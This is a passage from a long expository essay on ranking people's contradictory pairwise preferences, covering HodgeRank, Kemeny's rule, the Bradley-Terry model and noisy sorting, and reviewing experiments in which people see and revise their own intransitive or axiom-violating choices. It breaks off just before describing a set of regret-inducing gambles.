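Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, that separates the part of the pairwise margins that scores can explain from the remainder. In the 8-8-6 example, the margins, measured from one half, are 0.3 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C, and 0.1 for C over A. The method finds the scores whose differences fit these margins with the smallest sum of squared errors.

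If scores explained the margins perfectly, the margins around any loop would add up to zero, because going from A to B to C and back to A returns to the score it started from. Here they add up to 0.7. With the same number of judgments on each pair, the method assigns a third of this, about 0.23, to each comparison as the cyclic part, and the scores account for the rest:

| Comparison | Margin | Explained by scores | Cyclic remainder |
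|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| B over C | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| C over A | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.23 |

The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the original margins. The squared margins sum to 0.19 and the squared remainders to about 0.163, so about 86 percent of the variation is cyclic. Measuring margins as log-odds instead gives 84 percent.

The scores are 0.07, 0 and −0.07, so HodgeRank produces the same ordering as the other methods, but it also shows that the ordering accounts for only 14 percent of the variation. For the respondent with three 6-to-4 majorities, HodgeRank computes identical scores but a cyclic share of only 11 percent. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking and stress that cycles need not be errors. Even one person can produce them by judging options on several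 criteria. Decision analysts use a consistency ratio for a similar purpose.

The remainder measures departures from *scores*, which is a stricter standard than consistency. Someone who consistently ranks A, B, C and answers each pair once has margins of one half on all three pairs. Scores would require the gap between A and C to equal the sum of the other two gaps, but a single yes-or-no answer cannot show a larger gap. HodgeRank therefore treats 11 percent of these consistent answers as cyclic. The figure rises with the number of options, to 25 percent for the eight patient profiles in the kidney exchange survey and towards a third for very long lists. An analyst with one answer per pair should compare the remainder with these values rather than with zero.

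The location of the remainder matters as well as its size. Patient D, who is 18, wins every comparison with the kidney respondent's A, B and C. HodgeRank gives D the top score and the other three equal scores. Half of the variation is cyclic, but the cyclic part lies entirely in the triangle of A, B and C, so it gives no reason to doubt D's place. The transitive core gives the same partial ranking. Kemeny's rule also puts D first, but leaves three complete orderings tied for the places below. Jiang and colleagues expect this pattern to be common. People may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them.

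When some pairs have not been judged, judgments can also be inconsistent around longer loops even if every triangle the survey covers is consistent. HodgeRank measures these inconsistencies separately. They are more worrying because they can involve options that are far apart in the ranking.

The remainder also affects what the Bradley-Terry scores mean. In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) note that when preferences are intransitive, the model converges on the closest transitive approximation and mixes the real hierarchy with the effects of the cycle. In the 8-8-6 example, separating out the cyclic part on the log-odds scale gives A a score of 0.33, while the Bradley-Terry fit gives 0.27. Okahara and colleagues propose a model that estimates the hierarchy and the cyclic part together and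 shrinks the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it. The model also gives an uncertainty range for each part, which matters with only ten judgments per pair. Even if the respondent were indifferent between A and C, six or more of ten judgments would favour C about 38 percent of the time.

### Computing the ordering for longer lists

Checking every ordering quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Eight options have 40,320 orderings, which a computer can check almost instantly, but 20 options have about 2.4 quintillion. Finding the minimum-reversal ordering is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of options, and most computer scientists think none exists. Alon proved in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard even for a single respondent who answers every pair once.

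Kemeny's original problem of combining complete rankings is easy with two rankings, since either one is a solution. Researchers had shown by 2001 that four rankings are enough to make it hard, but the case of three stayed open until July 2026, when Peters proved that three are enough. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the argument after about four hours of work on that case. Peters then simplified it with the help of AI models and had it checked in the proof language Lean.

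These results concern the worst case. An earlier version of *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2013) proves that finding the swaps preference is equivalent to the linear ordering problem, which economists already solve when they arrange industries into a hierarchy. Analysts can therefore use its exact algorithms for lists of moderate size and its faster approximate ones for longer lists. But an approximate algorithm may return an ordering with slightly more contradictions than necessary, and that ordering may rank a different option first.

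HodgeRank takes much less computation because it solves a least-squares problem, and the number of operations grows as the cube of the number of options. A waiting list of 1,000 patients requires roughly a billion arithmetic operations, which is little work for a modern computer. The total size of the remainder can then be found by subtraction, but splitting the remainder into the parts due to triangles and to longer loops can take far more computation.

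### When the result is the person's true ordering

The nearest ordering may differ from the one the person holds. Apesteguia and Ballester give a condition under which the two match. They assume that the person has a true ordering but makes mistakes. If, for every pair of options, the person chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one from sets that contain both, the true ordering is a swaps preference. It is the only swaps preference if the data also include every possible set and the person always chooses the better option of each pair more often.

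The proof starts from any wrong ordering, which must have at least two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them affects only the choices of either option from sets containing both. It removes one swap for each choice of the better option and adds one for each choice of the worse. The better option has at least as many of these choices, so the total cannot rise. Repeating the exchange eventually produces the true ordering, so no other ordering can have a lower total.

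Several standard models of error meet the condition, including random noise in how a person values each option and occasional accidental choices. For pairs, the condition is that the person picks the better option more than half of the time. With enough judgments, the majorities would then form the true ordering without an algorithm. The 8-8-6 counts do not meet the condition for any ordering, because their majorities form a cycle. The theorem can apply to such a respondent only if the six judgments for C over A are due to chance in a small sample.

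Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study what an analyst can recover from small samples. In their model, each pair gets one answer, errors are independent, and the probability that an answer is right exceeds one half by at least a fixed amount. If all answers have the same error rate, the minimum-reversal ordering is the most probable true ordering. The same reasoning applies to repeated judgments. With an error rate of one third, the 8-8-6 counts are 16 times as probable under A, B, C as under either of the orderings with 14 contradictions.

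One answer per pair isn't enough to recover a long ordering exactly, because neighbouring options are compared directly only once, and that answer may be wrong. But Braverman and Mossel prove that the minimum-reversal ordering is very likely to be close to the true one, with no option misplaced by more than an amount that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Their assumptions also make the problem tractable, since their algorithm very probably finds the minimum-reversal ordering in polynomial time, although the running time rises steeply as the answers become close to random.

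Asking the same questions repeatedly can recover the exact ordering. Braverman and Mossel's follow-up, *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009), notes that the number of repetitions per question need only grow with the logarithm of the number of options. If a respondent errs one time in ten and answers a question ten times, the chance that at least half the answers are wrong is about 1 in 600.

Braverman and Mossel's proofs don't need errors to be strictly independent. They also work if each answer is more likely right than wrong whatever the other answers were. A systematic bias violates even this weaker requirement. Suppose a respondent's true ordering of three patients is A, B, C, but the survey always shows B to the left of A, and C to the left of both. The respondent, in a hurry, picks the patient on the left seven times in ten. C then beats B, B beats A, and C beats A, each seven times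 in ten. Kemeny's rule, the Bradley-Terry model and HodgeRank all return C, B, A, the reverse of the true ordering.

An analyst can't detect the problem from the output. There is no cycle, the cyclic share is 11 percent, and the swaps index is 9 out of 30, lower than for the 8-8-6 respondent. Asking each question a hundred times would make the wrong ordering look more certain without correcting it.

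The researcher can prevent this bias by randomising which side each patient appears on. Suppose the respondent picks the better patient nine times in ten when that patient is on the left and three times in ten when the patient is on the right. With half of the judgments in each arrangement, the better patient wins 60 percent overall and the methods recover the ordering A, B, C. Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, find more generally that presentation effects do not harm the swaps index if they average out across the ways of presenting the options.

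Randomising the sides does not help when the bias comes from an option itself. Apesteguia and Ballester's main example is a person who does not consider every option. Someone may prefer A to B but overlook A seven times in ten, perhaps because A's file is harder to read, and so choose B seven times in ten. The generalised index can correct for this by giving each choice of A more weight. But the analyst would have to know how often the person overlooks A, and can't infer that from the choices, because someone who prefers B and errs three times in ten would make the same ones.

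## Experiments that show people their own contradictory choices

An analyst who sees only a person's choices cannot tell whether that person overlooked an option or liked it less, but the person may be able to say. Psychologists and economists have therefore shown people their own contradictory choices, or let them choose again, and recorded which choices changed.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reported how people react to their own cyclic choices. Tversky designed two experiments around the kind of threshold rule the kidney respondent follows. Students chose between gambles in one and between college applicants in the other. He kept only those whose answers in a first session fitted the rule (8 of 18 for the gambles and 15 of 36 for the applicants), and most of them went on to give cyclic answers.

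In the interviews afterwards, one student accurately described his rule for the gambles, which was to take the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. None of the students who had judged applicants realised that their choices were cyclic, and a few denied it and asked to see the records. The vast majority said that people are and should be transitive.

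One student who agreed with transitivity said, when shown his own cycle, that he must have made a mistake somewhere. But when Tversky explained the rule behind the cycle, he called it a reasonable way to choose and thought he had probably used it before. He accepted both transitivity and a rule that violates it. Tversky did not give the students a chance to change their answers, so we can't tell from the interviews which of the two they would have given up. Tversky doubted that they were irrational, because such a rule saves effort and usually comes close to what the person wants, and he had designed the options to make it fail.

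Tversky also suggested that people overlook their own cycles because they rarely compare the latest option with one they have already rejected. He imagined a car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089 and adds accessories one at a time, each for a price that seems negligible. The car ends up costing $2,593, and the buyer might now prefer the basic model but may never compare the two.

### Retirement plans in seven formats

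In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020, revised 2021), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball showed people such comparisons and let them change their answers. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose hypothetical retirement investments. They invited 275 of the students to repeat the procedure two to four weeks later, and 237 returned.

All the questions came from one decision tree. The amounts varied between students, but one version went as follows:

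- At age 35 the investor chooses between A, which pays a sure $100,000 a year in retirement, and B, a risky portfolio with an even chance of doing well or badly.
- If B has done well by age 50, the investor chooses between E, a sure $150,000 a year, and F, an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000.
- If B has done badly, the investor chooses between C, a sure $72,000, and D, an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

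This gives five complete plans: A, BCE, BCF, BDE and BDF. The researchers presented them in seven formats, which they call frames. In four frames, students make decisions at particular points in the tree. In the other three, they compare the plans two at a time, shown as routes through the tree, lotteries in several stages, or one-stage lotteries. As a one-stage lottery, BDF is a 25 percent chance of $225,000, a 50 percent chance of $108,000 and a 25 percent chance of $52,000.

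Students could contradict themselves by choosing differently in two frames that describe the same decision, or by giving cyclic answers within one of the three frames that compare whole plans. The researchers paired the frames so that each pair tests one simple axiom. Together with transitivity and two technical assumptions, these axioms are equivalent to expected utility theory for choices over time. Splitting the theory this way meant the researchers did not have to explain a complicated principle to the students.

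After 37 initial choices, the students went through four stages of reconsideration. In the first, they saw each pair of conflicting choices from neighbouring frames on a computer and said whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices, or whether the choices should be the same. Students who wanted them to be the same then picked the one that better represented their preference. They could also change their minds and keep both choices, or reverse both. The second stage dealt with cycles. Students saw a list of the three, four or five plans involved and could rank them or tick a box to decline. The third and fourth stages repeated this for any contradictions that remained or that the revisions had created.

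As a placebo, the researchers also let students revise choices that were already consistent. These made up about half of the paired choices that students reconsidered. Students made conflicting choices consistent 46.0 percent of the time, but changed consistent ones only 1.9 percent of the time.

The table gives the share of possible contradictions among students who attended both sessions, before any reconsideration and at the end of the second session:

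| What differed between the two choices | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the student saw the parts of the tree that did not happen | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Whether the student decided after or before learning how B had done | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Whether the student also faced the earlier choice between A and B | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Whether the student chose step by step or between whole plans | 24.1% | 11.0% |
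| Whether the plans appeared as routes through the tree or as lotteries | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Whether the lotteries had several stages or one | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| All conflicts between frames | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Cycles within a frame | 38.1% | 5.3% |

Cycles were common at first, but far less common than they would have been if students had chosen at random. Tossing a coin for each of the ten pairs in a frame would have produced a cycle in about 88 percent of frames.

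### What the students did about cycles

Across both sessions, students faced 591 cycles and ranked the options in 431 of them, or 72.9 percent. When a student ranked the options, the program changed the student's pairwise answers to match, which automatically removed the cycle. The fall from 38.1 to 5.3 percent therefore mainly measures how willing students were to give a ranking. The researchers did not offer placebo rankings of plans that a student had already ordered consistently, so the 1.9 percent figure is not a baseline for cycles.

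The second session is a better test of whether the rankings lasted. Students averaged 1.1 cycles out of a possible three at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end, but 0.8 when they made new choices weeks later. Most had given a ranking whenever the researchers asked for one, yet many still contradicted themselves when they next compared the plans in pairs. They may never have had a settled order, or they may have had one and made errors.

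Benjamin and colleagues also asked why students declined to rank the options in the other 160 cases. In 46 percent of these, the student didn't know which option they preferred. In 15 percent the options seemed equally good, and in 14 percent ranking them was too hard. In 20 percent the student identified with a game-show winner described at the start of the survey, whose preferences among three prizes formed a cycle. The survey included this story so that students wouldn't think the researchers disapproved of cycles.

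These last answers are the closest the experiment came to finding intentional violations of transitivity, and they account for only about 5 percent of the cycles. More than twice as many cycles ended with students saying they did not know what they preferred. In all these cases, the swaps index would still have produced an order, and the Bradley-Terry model a set of scores.

On this screen, the kidney respondent could have refused to rank the three patients or given a ranking that breaks their ten-year rule. They would have had no way to say that the rule is right for pairs but that a choice among all three needs a further rule.

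### The axiom that students went on violating

Five of the six conflicts between frames became much less common. The exception was violations of the axiom that Benjamin and colleagues call Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices. It requires investors to make the same decisions at 50 whether or not the question includes the earlier choice between A and B. Students violated it in 13.9 percent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 percent at the end.

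Someone could have a reason to violate it. Suppose an investor would take the sure $72,000 if that were the only decision, but has already turned down a sure $100,000 at 35. The $72,000 may then feel like a loss, and the investor may gamble on D to get above $100,000 again. Benjamin and colleagues built a model of this kind, in which passing up a sure payment always makes people more willing to take risks. The revised choices did not fit the model, since roughly as many students became more cautious as became more daring.

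The researchers conclude that the violations may reflect real preferences for a minority of students, although they have no theory that predicts the direction. The rate may also have failed to fall because the choices at 50 that leave out A and B belong to two comparisons, so a student who revises them to agree with one neighbouring frame can create a conflict with the other. Students' explanations don't set this axiom apart, since those who kept a violation of it said that the situations were different enough 56 percent of the time, almost exactly the average for all six axioms.

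### Fitting an error model to the same choices

Benjamin and colleagues also analysed the choices in a way that needs no revisions. They assumed that each student has a fixed attitude to risk within each stage and that every departure from it is response error. In their model, a student picks the safer of two plans when

*x* + *ε* ≥ *κ*,

where *x* is the logarithm of the student's risk aversion, *κ* is the level at which someone would be indifferent between the two plans, and *ε* is a random error drawn separately for each question. They fitted this model to the choices between whole plans at every stage of both sessions. The variance of the errors fell by roughly 70 percent from the first choices to the last, but average risk aversion did not change systematically.

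This seems to conflict with the students' choices, because their revisions moved on average towards the riskier option. The model can account for both results. The estimated average risk aversion was low enough that most students would choose the riskier plan in every question if they made no errors. Errors push choices towards an even split and so make students look more cautious than they are. Based on the published estimates, on the questions where choosing the safer plan takes the least risk aversion, a student with average risk aversion would choose it about 37 percent of the time at the start and 26 percent at the end, with no change in preference.

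Simply counting safe choices would therefore have overestimated the students' caution, but fitting this model to their first choices would have given about the same average risk aversion as after all the revisions. Across the four stages of the first session, the 95 percent interval for the change in risk aversion runs from a 9 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. The comparison between sessions is much less precise. If the aim is to describe a group, as when a pension fund chooses a default portfolio, the error model may make it unnecessary to ask people again.

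The first choices are a much weaker guide for one person, because the errors are larger and there are only a few answers to average them over. The result also depends on the model having the right form. Benjamin and colleagues assumed that attitudes to risk don't change when all the amounts double, and estimates from the second session cast some doubt on this. More fundamentally, fitting a model that counts every violation as an error cannot show that some violations are not errors. Such a model could not account for the students who identified with the game-show winner, and fitting it would not have revealed that one axiom was different from the others.

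Analysts could not have predicted the revisions with a simpler method either, such as trusting the choices from whichever frame seems easiest to understand. Benjamin and colleagues tested whether students would revise towards those choices and, to their surprise, found no frame that predicted what students would choose on reflection.

They suggest that financial advisers could impose transitivity on clients' answers, since nearly all the students ended up making transitive choices. This result supports giving each client a consistent order, but not the particular order an algorithm would choose. Their main analysis does not compare students' own rankings with the orderings that contradict the fewest of their original answers, so it does not show how often imputing an order this way would give people the one they would have chosen themselves.

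### Revising without seeing the contradiction

Other experimenters let people choose again without pointing out a contradiction, which gives participants less reason to think that the experimenter wants consistency. Benjamin and colleagues review several experiments in which people faced the same choices over multiple rounds. Their choices generally moved closer to expected utility theory, in some cases only when they saw how their gambles turned out. Substantial violations usually remained.

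*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which people chose between lotteries over five rounds. The experimenters later returned to questions that participants had answered differently in the first and last rounds, and asked which lottery they preferred without saying which they had chosen first. Participants named their last choice 71 percent of the time and their first choice 25.5 percent of the time. This suggests that people had learned something about what they wanted, although the last choice was also more recent and perhaps easier to remember.

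Breig and Feldman (2019), in *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions*, describe a design in which participants use a slider to trade a higher chance of winning against a larger prize. They face 25 such problems twice and then revise some of their choices. Only the revised choice can count for payment, so participants have no reason to vary their answers to hedge. According to Benjamin and colleagues, an index of consistency with expected utility theory rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the way to its maximum of 1. The gain might have been larger if participants had been able to revise every choice.

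Breig and Feldman call a decision a mistake if the person would later revise it when offered the chance. In their pilot with 33 people, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to revise a choice when the screen reminded them what they had chosen. Some of the changes made without a reminder were probably failed attempts to put the slider back in the same place. If every change counts as correcting a mistake, the number of mistakes depends on whether people are reminded of their earlier choice.

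Revision is easiest to evaluate when there is a right answer. In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) studied the attraction effect, in which adding an option makes a clearly better one more popular. Participants had to buy petrol as cheaply as possible from offers that listed a quantity and a total price but not the price per litre. They had an incentive to choose quickly and could revise their choice for 20 seconds.

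In the first few seconds, participants disproportionately chose the offer that looked better next to the inferior one. This effect then disappeared in one experiment with 111 people and fell to about a third of its peak in another with 198. Not all of the decline came from people revising their choices, because slower participants were less susceptible from the start. More time helped people correct an error, but the effect remained large when the two main offers were equally good and neither choice was wrong. Someone choosing between two patients whom they consider about equally deserving is in a similar position.

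Letting people revise their decisions does not always reduce contradictions. In *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010) measured attitudes to risk both by asking people to choose and by asking them to state prices for gambles. The prices followed a well-known pattern that includes seeking risk when a gain is unlikely and avoiding it when a gain is likely. But even the same people showed different attitudes in the two tasks, and the difference remained after they could review and change their decisions. Stating a price is more complicated than choosing, and the researchers suggest that the extra mental effort may make such anomalies worse.

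A contradiction between a price and a choice can also be harder to recognise. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews experiments in which people often choose the gamble they value less highly. Suppose someone chooses a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but values the first gamble at $4 and the second at $5. If the prices are accurate, these answers imply a cycle. The person prefers the first gamble to the second, considers the second as good as $5, prefers $5 to $4, and considers $4 as good as the first gamble. Alternatively, people may weigh the gambles differently when pricing them than when choosing between them, so that no single preference lies behind both answers.

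### Whether the revised answer deserves more weight

Benjamin and colleagues treat a revised choice as closer to what the person would want after full deliberation and without reasoning errors. They draw on philosophers such as Peter Railton and Robert Goodin, who in 1986 linked a person's well-being to what that person would want under idealised conditions. They also use the economist Douglas Bernheim's 2016 framework, in which choices merit deference when people have processed the relevant information well.

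Letting people revise their own choices also answers part of the complaint by Infante and colleagues that economists invent a rational agent inside each person. Hausman replied in 2016 that a purified preference describes what matters to an actual person, who can accept or dispute the description. People can do that when they are shown their contradictions, but not when an algorithm repairs their answers.

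An hour in a laboratory is far from full deliberation, and deliberating more does not guarantee a better choice. Suppose a student gives the right answer in one frame and the wrong answer in another. On seeing the conflict, the student may resolve it by changing the right answer. Consistency within a session is therefore weak evidence that revised choices are better.

Agreement between sessions is more informative. If students had removed contradictions by changing answers arbitrarily, their final choices should have matched across the two sessions no more often than their first ones. Benjamin and colleagues found that agreement rose from 68.1 percent for first choices to 72.2 percent for final ones, compared with about 49 percent for random choices. Among students who faced the same amounts of money both times, it rose from 72.5 to 77.7 percent. So revision made students' choices slightly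 more stable. An algorithm might have raised agreement too, because pooling a student's answers to find the nearest consistent ordering also removes some random error. Nobody has checked whether students' later decisions outside the laboratory match their revised choices.

Demand effects, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the experimenter wants, are a serious alternative explanation. The low rate of placebo revisions rules out the simplest version, that students changed answers because someone invited them to. But students who thought the researchers wanted consistency would also have revised the conflicting choices and left the consistent ones alone. Students said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted in only 0.6 percent of revisions and 2.6 percent of refusals to revise. This is some evidence against demand effects, but people may not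 notice such pressure or admit to it.

Benjamin and colleagues identify two details that may have increased the pressure on students. The screen told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere. The word "but" hints at an error, so Benjamin and colleagues recommend "and" instead. The frames also used the same letters for matching options, which may have suggested that the choices should match. Students who kept a contradiction in the first stage met it again in the third, which may have added to the pressure. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) criticises related experiments for "education" or "preaching".

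Fatigue probably had the opposite effect, at least for conflicts between frames. Students spent about an hour on each session and reconsidered some 40 sets of choices. Those who said that two conflicting choices should be the same had to answer several more questions, while those who said the choices should differ had to answer only one, so a tired student had a reason to leave the choices unchanged. Some of the students who declined to rank a cycle said they were tired or that the task was too hard.

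Experimenters also need to know which revisions correct a mistake. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026, *When Are Decisions Improvable?*) tested other ways of identifying choices that someone with the same information and goals could improve on. Checking whether participants understood the question missed many objectively poor choices. Asking how confident they were was also unreliable, because people often reported low confidence when they were nearly indifferent, unsure what should matter, or worried that a gamble might turn out badly. People can be willing to revise for similar reasons. In about 9 percent of the revisions that Benjamin and colleagues recorded, students said that some of the options were equally good to them.

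People may construct preferences while answering, in which case a revision cannot recover an earlier preference. Students attributed 46 percent of their revisions to a mistake, but for another 38 percent they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret this as students coming to understand their preferences better, but the experiment could equally have helped create those preferences.

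Experiments that show two descriptions together raise the same problem. Benjamin and colleagues discuss two such experiments, in which people chose between medical or public-health programmes described by lives saved, lives lost, or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share choosing the risky programme fell between the shares for each description alone. James Druckman, who ran one of the experiments, took choices in the combined version to reveal preferences unaffected by framing. Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and Tversky, who ran the other, held that such data cannot establish what a person really prefers when different descriptions lead to different choices.

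The agreement between sessions counts against an extreme version of this view, in which people invent every answer on the spot. But a preference can be stable because people construct it the same way each time, and it may change when the procedure does. The share of conflicts between frames had fallen from 22.4 to 11.0 percent by the end of the first session, and was 15.1 percent when students made new choices weeks later. They kept some of the consistency even though four in five of them faced different amounts of money and could not simply repeat their old answers. They may have learned what they wanted, or that the researchers would check for contradictions.

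Benjamin and colleagues propose asking people whether they want to change a revised choice back to their original one, a further placebo that could help separate these explanations. Someone who has corrected a mistake should decline, but someone who was only following the experimenter's lead, or whose preference depends on the latest question, might accept.

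## Experiments that ask people to choose between a principle and their choices

Benjamin and colleagues showed students their contradictory choices without stating an axiom. Other experimenters have shown people the axiom itself. People whose choices violate it can then change their choices, reject the axiom or leave the conflict unresolved, and their response should help show whether the violation was a mistake or intentional.

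In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions that tend to produce violations of choice axioms, discussed the results with them and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, note that this study and a later one by MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. But the early experiments were small and offered weak incentives or none. The experimenter also often guided the discussion, so some participants may have agreed with an axiom out of politeness.

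### Arguments for and against an axiom

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices between gambles like those Allais had shown Savage. People who had violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, and people who had followed it read an argument for Allais's pattern of choices. When they chose again, violating the principle was still the most common response.

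In 2024 Humphrey and Kruse published a larger version of the experiment, with 147 people and real payments. At first 60 people violated the principle, and 61 did so after reading the argument against their own choices. Of the original 60, 32 switched to following the principle, while 33 of the other 87 switched to violating it. People had initially violated the principle in both possible directions at similar rates, but afterwards 50 of the 61 violations matched the pattern Allais had defended.

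In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, more than half of the people who had violated the principle revised their choices after hearing the argument for it, much as Savage did. But more than a third of those who had followed the principle revised theirs after hearing the opposite argument. The first result alone could have led Humphrey and Kruse to conclude that most violations were mistakes, but people who revise after hearing one side may simply have found the argument persuasive.

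Both experiments tested the sure-thing principle, so they leave open whether people would defend a cycle as readily.

### Letting an axiom choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, whether they wanted choices made for them according to an axiom. The researchers did not argue for any axiom, and they paid participants according to their decisions.

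In the first stage, participants saw 18 rules, each drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For example, if a participant selected the transitivity rule and chose lottery A over B and B over C, A would be chosen over C on their behalf. Participants who did not select the rule would choose between A and C themselves. Participants were told not to select a rule if they thought it would sometimes fail to give them their favourite option.

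Six of the 18 rules were axioms, six were their opposites and six were meaningless. For someone who had chosen A over B and B over C, the rule opposite to transitivity would choose C over A. People who select rules to please the experimenter, or to avoid making a decision themselves, should also select the opposites. On average, about 85 percent of participants selected each axiom and about 10 percent selected each opposite. For transitivity, the figures were 83 and 11 percent.

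Nielsen and Rehbeck then gave participants 33 choices between lotteries, taken from earlier experiments that had found violations. People were no more likely to follow an axiom if they wanted to. They violated the axioms they had selected 30 percent of the time and the others 24 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Of those who had selected transitivity, 43 percent violated it at least once.

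In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the choices they had made, with an explanation of what the rule would have chosen. They could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The original decisions and the revised ones could all count for payment. The table shows what participants did, in percent:

| Rule (number of violations) | Changed lotteries to comply | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Made other changes |
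|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms (468) | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| Transitivity (41) | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (63) | 78 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Independence (96) | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| Opposite of transitivity (22) | 0 | 50 | 23 | 27 |

The last column covers people who changed their lottery choices but remained inconsistent, and any who changed both the choices and the rule.

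Participants settled 27 of the 41 transitivity violations by changing their lottery choices to comply and only 2 by dropping transitivity. When the rule was the opposite of transitivity, they dropped it half the time and never changed their choices to obey it. So they were not simply changing their choices to fit any rule they had selected.

### What selecting transitivity commits people to

Participants who select transitivity agree in advance to let an algorithm impose a consistent answer, whatever they would have chosen themselves. Eighty-three percent agreed to this without knowing which lotteries the rule would apply to, even though people generally dislike having choices made for them. In another version of the experiment, where participants had to pay $1 to make the choice themselves, they selected the rules slightly more often.

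Participants consented to a rule that supplied an answer they had not yet given, though. People might object more strongly to an analyst who repairs a cycle by reversing an answer they have already given.

The result also depends on which two choices the rule is applied to. Under the rule, the kidney respondent's choices of A over B and B over C imply A over C, which puts A first. Either of the other two pairs of choices puts a different patient first. Accepting transitivity therefore gives no more reason to pick one of the three orders than counting contradictions did.

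Consent is more useful when only some of the answers could plausibly be wrong. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's tests of transitivity used a price list, in which people compare the same gamble with a series of sure amounts. Suppose someone chooses the gamble over $5 but $4 over the gamble. Since everyone prefers $5 to $4, these answers form a cycle, and the mistake must be in one of the two choices about the gamble. Many participants who switched back and forth like this corrected their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that software allowing only one switch might help people express what they want.

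Most of the 41 violations probably came from the price list. Bayle and colleagues note that violations were rare in the other two transitivity tests, where one lottery was clearly better than the rest, and that those few were probably due to inattention. People who lose track on a price list, or overlook an obviously better lottery, have little reason to defend their answers. The 66 percent revision rate is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat a cycle like the kidney respondent's, where there is a reason for every answer.

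### Reanalysing the axioms one at a time

Nielsen and Rehbeck's overall figures combine six axioms, but 194 of the 468 violations concern one axiom, first-order stochastic dominance. It requires people to choose one lottery over another if it gives them at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. Bayle and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data one axiom at a time and gave each participant equal weight. For each axiom, they tested whether participants changed their choices to comply with it more often than they changed them to comply with its opposite. They found a clear difference for only two axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

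Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that someone who chooses A from A, B and C also chooses A from A and B alone. Anyone whose pairwise choices form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) must violate it, because whichever option they choose from all three, they choose another over it in one of the pairs.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of these two axioms because both are easy to apply, whereas most of the others involve mixtures of lotteries. One exception is consistency, which requires people to make the same choice each time they face the same options. It is even simpler, but showed no clear difference from its opposite, probably because there was too little data. Participants corrected 79 percent of their consistency violations, but only 5 percent had selected the opposite rule, which left 7 violations for comparison.

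The lack of a difference therefore does not show that people meant to violate the other axioms. Bayle and colleagues interpret violations of independence as a rejection of that axiom, which fits the persistence that Humphrey and Kruse found. But in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, participants dropped independence after only 16 percent of violations and left 47 percent unresolved. They may have rejected the axiom or not understood how their choices violated it.

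Bayle and colleagues also ran a preregistered online replication with 451 people in the United States. They tested independence of irrelevant alternatives because too few people select and violate the opposite of transitivity to allow a useful comparison. The original percentages below come from the laboratory experiment:

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the axiom | 83% | 78% |
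| Selected its opposite | 12% | 51% |
| Average share of violations corrected to fit the axiom | 71% | 21% |
| Average share of violations corrected to fit its opposite | 17% | 7% |

People again corrected more violations of the axiom than of its opposite, but the effect fell from about 1.3 standard deviations to 0.5. The drop from 71 to 21 percent matters more to a researcher deciding whether to ask respondents again, because most violations in the replication remained even though these participants had selected the axiom. Half of the participants also selected a rule that makes no sense, which suggests many had not read it carefully or had not understood it.

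The replication did not cover transitivity, so the case that people treat cycles as mistakes still depends on the original 41 violations and the 22 violations of the opposite rule.

### Gambles that give people a reason to cycle

Fabian Herweg and three colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from an experiment in Bonn, reported in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They thought Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms in several ways. An axiom may look more sensible next to an absurd opposite. A simple rule also seems right when nothing on the screen suggests a reason to break it, a point Benjamin and colleagues had made earlier. And because only people who had selected an axiom could revise, the design could not identify anyone who rejected transitivity from the start and kept violating it.

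Herweg and colleagues therefore left out the opposite rules and used gambles that might make people anticipate regret. One set of three gambles paid the following amounts, depending on a single random draw:

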